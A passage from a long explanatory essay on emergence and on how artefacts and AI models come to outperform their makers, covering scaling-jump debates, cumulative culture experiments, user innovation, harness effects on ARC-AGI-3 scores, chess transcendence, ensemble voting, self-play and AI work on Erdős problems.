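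Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability result from the choice of score, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they set many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

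Their argument explains the jump, but the jump still matters. An accountant who needs the right total can't use a model that gets nine digits out of ten correct, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for her. The model becomes useful to her only with the last few points of per-step accuracy.

The explanation also doesn't cover every case equally well. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, but they noted that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. For these, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. For example, on a four-option test where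 the right answer is equally often in each position, a model that is always certain of the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter gets 0.75, which is twice as good, even though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Jumps that remain

Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match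 accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump, a fairly smooth climb or even a temporary decline, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues found a true threshold, since no model with fewer than three layers succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded. They saw similar clusters when they randomly reset the last layer of larger language models and retrained them to answer multiple-choice questions. So even a real jump may occur above the smallest size at which a model could have learned the task.

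Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models to see what changes during training. They used copies saved during the training of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. In one task, a model read a sequence that ended in 9, then the same sequence without the final 9, and had to predict the missing number. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed tiny for a long time, then shot up between one saved copy and the next. Most copies were 1,000 training steps apart, less than 1 per cent of the run. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it never came. It came earlier on average in larger models, and all those with 160 million parameters or more learned the task.

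The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another located what had followed that token earlier. Together, these two patterns are enough to continue a repeated sequence. Baherwani and colleagues then imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved after the jump on the copy saved before it. This gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability, which is good evidence that the new patterns caused the jump, at least in small models doing simple tasks. It does not show that a frontier model's ability to write software arrived in the same way.

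Krakauer and colleagues think much of this debate has been about the wrong thing. In physics, emergence requires a simpler description that works at a higher level, not a jump or a surprise. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues would call a model's ability emergent only if the network has formed a comparably simple internal structure that accounts for it. A sudden improvement isn't enough, because a computer program may also do nothing useful until someone adds the last missing loop, and that isn't considered emergence.

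Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems whose order comes from simple parts interacting, such as crystals, from those that absorb it from a complicated environment, such as brains and language models. If a model has read countless sums, training may have built its ability to add piece by piece. One possible case of real emergence is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because they thought the evidence that the network relied on it was weak.

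By their standard, the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are better evidence of emergence than any jump in test scores. A short description, "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed", predicts what the model will do without mentioning millions of parameters. But researchers have such descriptions for only a few abilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

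### Sudden, predictable, or better than people

Even if every ability appeared suddenly, it might still be predictable, and it might not exceed human ability. Water freezes suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. GPT-3's skill at addition looked sudden and surprised people, but it was still worse than that of a careful schoolchild with a pencil. Chess machines, by contrast, improved gradually over decades until one beat Kasparov, as their builders had expected would eventually happen.

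Forecasting a language model's abilities is harder than the smooth curves suggest. Wei and colleagues found that the models' prediction error on some of the "emergent" tasks had been falling long before their scores rose, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise. The ten-step task shows one reason. A forecaster who expects 90 per cent accuracy per step will predict a score of 35 per cent, but if the true accuracy is 95 per cent, the score will be 60 per cent. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the best available forecast for a single model may sometimes be only a probability of success.

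Wei and colleagues compared models with smaller models and with guessing, so none of the jumps in performance they collected was evidence that a model had surpassed people. Showing that a model performs better than people requires giving both the same task, and the result does not depend on whether the model's ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues point out that calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for over a century using functions that engineers deliberately built in.

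They expect many abilities of language models to exceed human ability in the same way, but they would not call this intelligence, which they take to mean solving many problems with few ideas and little effort. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it concerns how a machine reaches its answers, not how good they are. By this standard, Kasparov was more intelligent than Deep Blue even though he lost the match, because Deep Blue searched through billions of moves to choose one.

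## How many makers and users take a technology beyond its designers

The parts of an emergent whole can also be people, who have purposes of their own, unlike the cells in Conway's game. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Languages are an example. Generations of English speakers changed the grammar and vocabulary of English, though most only wanted other people to understand them.

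The economist Friedrich Hayek adapted Ferguson's phrase for the title of an essay. He complained that people since the ancient Greeks had sorted everything into the natural and the artificial, which left no place for things that people bring about without planning them, which he called *spontaneous orders*. One of his examples was a footpath through rough country. The first walkers each pick their own way, trying only to get across. Whoever treads down the bushes makes that route a little easier, so the next walker is more likely to take it, and eventually nearly everyone uses the same path.

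In a 1945 article, Hayek imagined tin becoming scarce because someone had found a new use for it or a source of supply had failed. The price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin, though hardly any of them know why. No official could collect all the facts they act on, such as what each could use instead of tin. Hayek thought that if someone had designed the price system, people would have hailed it as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind.

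A spontaneous order can achieve something that none of its participants knows how to do, but it can also do harm for centuries. Chinese families continued to bind their daughters' feet partly because they feared that a daughter with unbound feet would not find a husband, and a family that gave up the custom while others kept it took that risk.

### Improvements over many generations

Unlike the footpath, which nobody made on purpose, a kayak is strictly an artefact, but its builder usually copies a design he did not work out himself. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson explain such designs by *cumulative culture*. People copy whoever seems to do best. Now and then someone changes the design, deliberately or by mistake, and others copy the change if it seems to help. After many generations, the result can be a technology that no individual could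 have created alone, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*. This is a form of selection, like Thompson's circuit experiment, except that the people who produce the variants may have some idea of what will work.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich illustrate this with Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition. In 1846 ice trapped his two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men eventually died. Inuit families had lived in the area for generations, with snow houses, sledges and seal-hunting equipment that the sailors did not know how to make. The sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit and had nearly two years on the ice before they abandoned the ships, but could not reinvent what the Inuit had inherited. The comparison is a little unfair, because the island might not have fed so many men even if they had been skilled hunters.

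Henrich's example of bitter manioc shows that people can also benefit from a technique without knowing what it does. The root releases cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who relied on her own experience would see no reason to do more. But the cyanide that remains can poison people slowly over years, so she would do better to copy her mother's method.

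Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested in 2019 whether a technology can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same. They gave students in Lille a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The students could put a weight at any of 12 positions on each of the wheel's four spokes, which allowed 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. The wheel turns more easily if the weights are close to the axle. It also starts faster if they are placed unevenly so that its centre of mass begins higher up.

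The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then predicted which wheel would finish first in each of ten pairs. Everyone except the first student in each chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their results. On their final attempts, the first students averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. By the end of the chains, the average was 145.7 metres per hour, or just under 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour. The average prediction score barely changed, going from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47.

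In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about just one of these factors did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other, probably because the theory led them to try fewer kinds of wheel.

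The experiment is good evidence that a design can improve without its makers understanding it any better. It doesn't show that a group can outdo one persistent person, because nobody had 25 attempts alone. A physicist could also have calculated the best arrangement without rolling the wheel, but nobody can yet calculate the best design for much of what people have inherited.

### How much understanding matters

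The students had some understanding, since they did better than they would have by guessing. Olivier Morin, who studies how traditions spread, objects in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding. He points out that the students avoided arrangements that would have reduced both the wheel's acceleration and its speed. Derex's team agrees that these intuitions helped, and thinks they sped up the improvement. A Gothenburg group ran its own version of the experiment and reports in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* that participants applied general technical knowledge to a wheel that was supposed to be unfamiliar.

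Other experiments give understanding a larger role. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study that used Derex's framework found that understanding a technology's structure did help people improve it. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes people who had never made a basket but planned and built one, and who refined their designs even when working alone. But a simple basket is much easier to reason about than a bow, so these results may not apply to the technologies Boyd and his colleagues have in mind.

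Understanding probably matters most when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who know why a technique works can adapt it when the usual materials run out, while people who only copy it may be stuck. The later history of manioc fits this argument. Portuguese traders took the plant to Africa without the Amazonian way of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a problem in parts of the continent. People who knew the purpose of the washing and waiting could have worked out a substitute.

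Small improvements to a single method also run out eventually. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* gives the example of chimpanzees that bite the ends of branches to make crude spears. Even if they copied one another perfectly and combined their best methods, biting would crush and dampen the fibres, which would limit how sharp the points could get. People got past that limit by using other things in nature, such as the sharp edges of broken stone, but someone had to notice that a stone edge cuts before anyone could start to refine it.

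Derex's colleagues accept that human intelligence plays a part, and Boyd told Scientific American only that the evidence on balance favours culture. Even the critics' account leaves room for a kayak that is better than any of its makers could have designed alone. That is an individual comparison. The collective comparison is less favourable to the kayak, because its design consists of what all those makers contributed and what the sea taught them about which changes worked. (The makers of an AI model trained on human writing include, in this broad sense, everyone who wrote it.)

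### When users find another purpose

An artefact's purpose can change as well as its design. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word *exaptation* for a feature that is useful for something other than what selection originally shaped it to do. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm or helped them attract mates before any of them flew. Selection then reshaped some feathers for flight, so an exaptation can start a long series of improvements.

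The phonograph had a similar history. Thomas Edison invented it in 1877 and listed ten uses for it in an article the following year. Dictating letters came first and music fourth, after books for blind people and lessons in elocution. A company that leased phonographs to offices did badly. In November 1889 Louis Glass, who managed a phonograph company in San Francisco, put a machine in a saloon and charged customers a nickel to hear a recording through a tube. It took in more than $1,000 in about six months, and entertainment gradually became the main business.

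Edison had foreseen that the phonograph would be used for music, but not how important that use would become. Whether the machine got better depends on what it is used for. Emile Berliner's gramophone, which played flat discs, was better for selling music because a factory could stamp out copies cheaply. But its owner could not record on it, so it was useless for dictation, the first purpose on Edison's list. Offices kept using cylinder machines for dictation for decades.

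Users found a new purpose for text messaging, though the product hardly changed. In the 1980s, European engineers planning a shared digital network for mobile phones realised that the channel used to set up calls had spare capacity. They allowed 140 bytes for each message, enough for 160 seven-bit characters. Their plans let phones send messages as well as receive them, but operators expected to use the service largely for notices, such as voicemail alerts. In 1995 customers sent an average of 0.4 messages a month. By the end of 2000 the average was 35, partly because teenagers with prepaid phones had found that a text cost less than a call.

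The messages had not become longer, and the service worked just as well as before for voicemail alerts, its first purpose, but far more people wanted it. It is poorly suited to one later use, sending login codes to bank customers, because a thief who persuades the phone company to transfer a customer's number will receive the codes.

### The designer fallacy and its limits

The philosopher Don Ihde used the term *designer fallacy* for the belief that designers can build a technology's purposes and uses into it. He modelled it on the "intentional fallacy", literary critics' term for the belief that an author's intentions settle what a text means. Ihde thought a single technology can have several stable uses, depending on who adopts it and where.

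The histories of the phonograph and the text message support only a weak version of the claim that users take a technology beyond its designers. In both cases, the designers had considered what became the main use but misjudged how many people would want it. Designers also limit what users can do. Users could not dictate letters to a gramophone because it only played recordings, and heart pacemakers do almost exactly what their designers meant them to do.

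The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that users can also influence a technology's design, because different groups see different problems in the same object. They called this *interpretive flexibility*. In their main example, athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s exciting and impressive, while many women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Manufacturers who wanted to sell to these women and older men had a reason to try lower wheels, which the young men had never asked for.

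John Dunlop introduced air-filled tyres in 1888, and their supporters saw them as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, and spectators laughed at the fat tyres. Then riders who used them began to win races, and the other racers accepted them as a way to go faster. The tyre succeeded when people redefined the problem it solved, as Pinch and Bijker emphasise, but the racers redefined it because they were losing. The tyres had improved the bicycle's speed, a measure that the sceptics already accepted.

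### What an artefact is for

To judge whether an artefact has become better or worse "for its purpose", we need to know its purpose, and philosophers disagree about how to determine that. One view is that the designer's intention determines an artefact's function. This works well for new inventions and for things that fail. A smoke alarm that has never detected smoke because its sensor is faulty is still for detecting smoke. Pipe cleaners are harder to explain on this view, since many people who have never owned a pipe now buy them for children's crafts. A defender can reply that manufacturers now intend them for crafts, but in that case the manufacturers took their intention from their customers.

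Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Beth Preston look instead at why people keep making a thing. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive and have offspring. Similarly, manufacturers went on making record players because people used earlier ones to listen to music, so playing music became their function. One difficulty is that Edison's first phonograph had no predecessors, so on this view it had no proper function, even though Edison could easily tell whether it worked. Preston accepts that result. Another difficulty is that people have made lucky charms for centuries because buyers wrongly believe they ward off harm.

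The Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tried to combine the strengths of both views. They start with a *use plan*, a series of steps for achieving a goal with an object. An object has a function relative to such a plan if people have good reason to believe it can do what the plan requires. Designers usually supply the plan, but users can devise their own, as Glass did when he put a phonograph in a saloon.

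The dispute affects what counts as a malfunction, but it doesn't change what the object can do. Two people can disagree about whether a gramophone is a failed dictation machine or a successful music player and still agree about how well it does each job. To claim that an artefact is superior in performance, we need to state a task, which need not be the artefact's official function.

### How often users innovate

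To estimate how often users change the product itself, the economist Eric von Hippel traced 111 innovations in scientific instruments, such as electron microscopes, in a 1976 study. He found that users had developed about 77 per cent of them. Typically, a scientist built a prototype to measure something that existing instruments could not, then published the results, and a manufacturer later produced a version for sale.

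The share of innovations that came from users varied widely by industry. In his 1988 book *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel put it at 67 per cent for the equipment that makes semiconductors and circuit boards, but only 10 per cent for engineering plastics and 6 per cent for tractor shovels. He argued that innovations tend to come from whoever expects to profit most from them. A company that improves its own chip-making equipment can benefit immediately, while a plastics maker can sell a better plastic to thousands of customers, none of whom would gain enough to develop it alone.

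Innovation by ordinary consumers is less common but still substantial. Von Hippel and his colleagues surveyed 1,173 British adults and estimated that about 6 per cent, or nearly three million people nationally, had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years. Surveys elsewhere gave about 5 per cent in the United States and about 4 per cent in Japan. Mountain bikes began this way in the 1970s, when cyclists in California fitted old, strong frames with fat tyres and better brakes to ride down rough tracks. These bikes were better than ordinary ones on hillsides, though slower on roads.

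These figures show where innovations came from, but not how often users make things worse. The early studies covered only successful innovations, so they left out the prototypes that scientists abandoned. The consumer surveys relied on people's own reports, and most of the changes may have been useful only to the person who made them. A scientist who redesigns a microscope also becomes one of its makers. The microscope may then do things that its original designers could not have achieved, but she counts among the makers when we ask whether it has surpassed them collectively.

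### The same AI model in two arrangements

People can also change what an artefact achieves without altering it. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures this unusually clearly in AI models. Its simple puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. An AI that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25 per cent.

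A language model needs other software, called a *harness*, to play the games. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on the model's moves, and controls what it can see of its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for one model in two harnesses. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

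Astra has a setting for how much reasoning it does, and ARC Prize tested all six levels:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different effort settings, but the adapter was cheaper and more than 35 points ahead at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

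OpenAI had given a likely explanation five weeks earlier. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also support this explanation.

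The phonograph succeeded in saloons, which were not the main setting its inventor had in mind. The ARC-AGI-3 results are almost the reverse, because the models did worse when testers departed from the setup OpenAI had trained them for. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

A high score can also mislead if it is mostly due to the people who wrote the harness. The Decoder reports that in an earlier test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but accepts general settings that are available to every customer, if testers report them clearly. By that standard the adapter is legitimate,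 since it improves Astra's memory but gives it no information about the games.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. The human results came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize recruited without selecting for skill at puzzles, so this compares Astra with ordinary people, not its engineers. Those people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter is the fairer of the two harnesses for comparing Astra with them. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing models with one another because it gives them all the same conditions. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do, and it does not claim that Astra can learn any skill a person can.

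## How AI systems trained on human work come to outperform people

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text that people wrote. Systems that started out as imitators now beat people at many tasks. This is surprising, because a perfect imitator of weak chess players would blunder as often as they do. Models can do better partly because they draw on many people at once, and partly because developers no longer rely on imitation alone.

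### A chess model that outplays its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to study how a model can outperform every source that produced its training data, which they call *transcendence*. They trained separate models on human games from the website Lichess, using players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. (Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, and masters are usually well above 2000.) The models received only the moves and result of each game, with no board, rules or ratings, and learned to predict how each record continued.

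How such a model plays depends on a setting called *temperature*. The model gives every possible continuation a probability. At temperature 1, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At any other temperature τ, it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model more likely to play the move that is most common among the players it learned from. Suppose that in a certain position 40 per cent of players find the good move, 30 per cent make one mistake and 30 per cent make another. A model that has learned these habits exactly plays the good move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, 47 per cent at 0.5, 90 per cent at 0.1, and practically always at 0.001.

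Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary in their simplest setting. If every source contributes equally to the data in every position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 scores exactly the average of its sources, which can't be higher than the best source's score.

At temperature 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. The researchers estimated these ratings from 300 games per model against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

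Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In games played by the model with the lowest cap, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data was less diverse. They compared the moves players chose in common positions and found less variety as the cap rose. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 is not like a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The explanation is plausible, though they could measure variety only in positions that occur often, which are mostly openings and endings. They also say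 that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. A rating of 1500 is ordinary, and many people could beat all three models.

A model's weak play can also hide what it has learned. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a player of a given rating would make. They chose positions where it blundered when set to imitate the weakest players but found the best move when set to imitate the strongest. At every setting, simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the network's internal states with about 96 per cent accuracy. After retraining of only the last layer, the network at its lowest setting chose the best move 82.8 per cent of the time, up from 14.4 per cent. A developer who judged Maia-2 by its play at that setting would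 have badly underestimated it, though it did not surpass its sources, because it had learned from strong players as well as weak ones.

### When a vote helps

Suppose five advisers vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6 per cent. The chance that exactly four are right is 25.9 per cent, and the chance that all five are right is 7.8 per cent. The majority is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such advisers, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

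If all five advisers get their opinions from the same newspaper and always agree, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, and the other four add nothing to the first. If the advisers are independent but each is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32 per cent.

Most real groups fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. For averages of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) draws on a result by the statistician Leslie Kish. If any two estimates have errors with correlation ρ, then n of them are worth only

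n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, five advisers are worth two and a half, and no number of advisers is ever worth more than four.

Language models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test of 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87 per cent of them chose the same wrong answer. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

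Human crowds also perform less well than their reputation suggests. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports ample evidence that a crowd outperforms its average member, but only some evidence that it outperforms its best members, which is the standard a model must meet for transcendence.

### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way to do better than each member of a group. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three:

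- *Skill denoising* cancels out the separate errors of people who all know something about a question.
- *Skill selection* takes each answer from people who know the subject, such as law from lawyers and codes from cryptographers.
- *Skill generalization* puts together what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

To test all three, the researchers built a large network of facts about fictional people, places and other things, so that no model could have been trained on the facts before. They created simulated experts, each with a partly wrong copy of the network, and had each expert write paragraphs of simple statements. They trained language models on these paragraphs and had the models complete statements such as "The employer of X is".

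In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and was wrong about the rest. When each knew only 20 per cent, a model trained on 100 experts still got over 80 per cent right at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. Temperature 0 works like a vote among the experts. The right answer could easily win with about 20 votes because the questions had many possible answers, and the wrong votes were scattered among them, with only one or two for each.

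To study selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert different strengths, though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts overall. They also varied how closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. When enough experts kept to those subjects, the model's answers were almost perfect.

Selection can work even without a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer gets 90 per cent of legal questions right and 50 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the mixture scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82 per cent. If both write equally about everything, it scores 70. The earlier proof doesn't cover the first case because it assumed that the sources contribute equally everywhere.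 For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model imitating the mixture can beat both only if the expert who writes more on a question also tends to be better at it. On subjects where badly informed people write the most, training on their text would have the opposite effect.

Generalization was much harder. If one expert knows which town a painter was born in, and another knows which river the town stands on, a model trained on both might name the river by the painter's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues included 80,000 examples of such two-step facts in the training data, each within a single expert's knowledge. They then tested the model on two-step questions that no single expert could answer. It got 34 per cent right, against about 20 per cent for a shortcut based on which words tend to occur together. Varying the wording of the one-step facts raised this to 37 per cent. When the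 model wrote down the intermediate step first, it got over 60 per cent. Writing "the town is Y" splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could answer.

The experiment shows that all three processes can happen, but not how much each contributes to a commercial chatbot. Abreu and colleagues also left out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that cannot be assembled from its sources. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) offers partial evidence that this can happen. In one experiment, a small model received five integers and had to work out which combination of arithmetical operations had produced them. It could recover combinations that never appeared in its training data and write them out in symbols. The standard design of language models therefore does not make such discoveries impossible, but it is still unknown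 whether training on messy human text produces them.

Language models also outperform people at predicting the next word, the one task that their first training directly rewards. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) discusses why this is a problem for psychologists who want to use them as models of human readers. The models predict too well for this purpose because they have been trained on far more text than anyone could read and have better short-term memory for what came earlier in the text.

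### Practice against a check

Developers can also let a system learn by practising instead of by imitating people. The best-known examples are DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and then from games against itself. The next year's version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. After three days of practice, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then used the same method in AlphaZero to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi.

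The method is a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these figures to look ahead and choose a move, which is usually better than the network's own first choice.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices are closer to the search's choices, and its estimates are closer to the actual results.
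5. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger.

The network never needs a teacher that plays better than the finished program, because the search keeps finding moves slightly better than those the network would choose on its own. Samuel's checkers program had practised in a similar way.

Practice also exposes a system to situations missing from the examples it imitates. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) discusses chess networks that copy the choices of a searching program but do not search themselves. Such a network plays slightly worse than its teacher, so it gets into positions that the teacher's games did not cover. Practice gives it experience of the positions its own mistakes lead to.

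In all these games, the check is the rule that determines who has won, which contains no strategy for choosing moves. A check can be much weaker than the system it trains because recognising a solution is often far easier than finding one. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but a schoolchild could check the multiplication in an afternoon.

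Developers now train language models in much the same way on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method, with no human-written solutions to copy, had raised one model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so developers need hard problems that it can sometimes solve.

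Researchers disagree about how much this training adds. A group led from Tsinghua University found in 2025 that it made models much more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. But when given hundreds of attempts, models without the training solved more problems than models with it. On this evidence, the training made existing abilities more reliable but did not extend them. Ashby would have considered that a large gain, since he thought the mark of genius was the ability to reject bad ideas.

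### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because answers are right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of simple word problems that OpenAI ran about five years earlier. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent. An AI model scored 55 per cent, which delighted the researchers.

The usual check for proofs is Lean, a programming language in which people can write an argument precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. The Russian-language report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which AI agents propose proofs, Lean rejects faulty steps, and the agents try again. It solved nine of 353 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars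 each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The full system used an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate its agents. When the researchers later tried a simple loop of writing and checking on the same nine problems, it also solved them all, but cost more on the hardest ones.

Open problems allow a rough comparison between an AI system and human effort as a whole, because no one is known to have solved them. But some have defeated generations of mathematicians, while others have had hardly any attention. A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found published solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, and that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

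Bloom later helped to design a fairer test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 interesting and difficult problems that were still open in August 2026, and required AI systems to settle them in Lean without human help. Each system could spend $300 on each problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and four other systems solved none. These scores are low only by a very high standard, since every mathematician who had tried the same problems had also failed, and $300 would not buy much of a mathematician's time. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* adds that a system might find an argument but fail to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI (2026), which counts solutions from any source, reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October.

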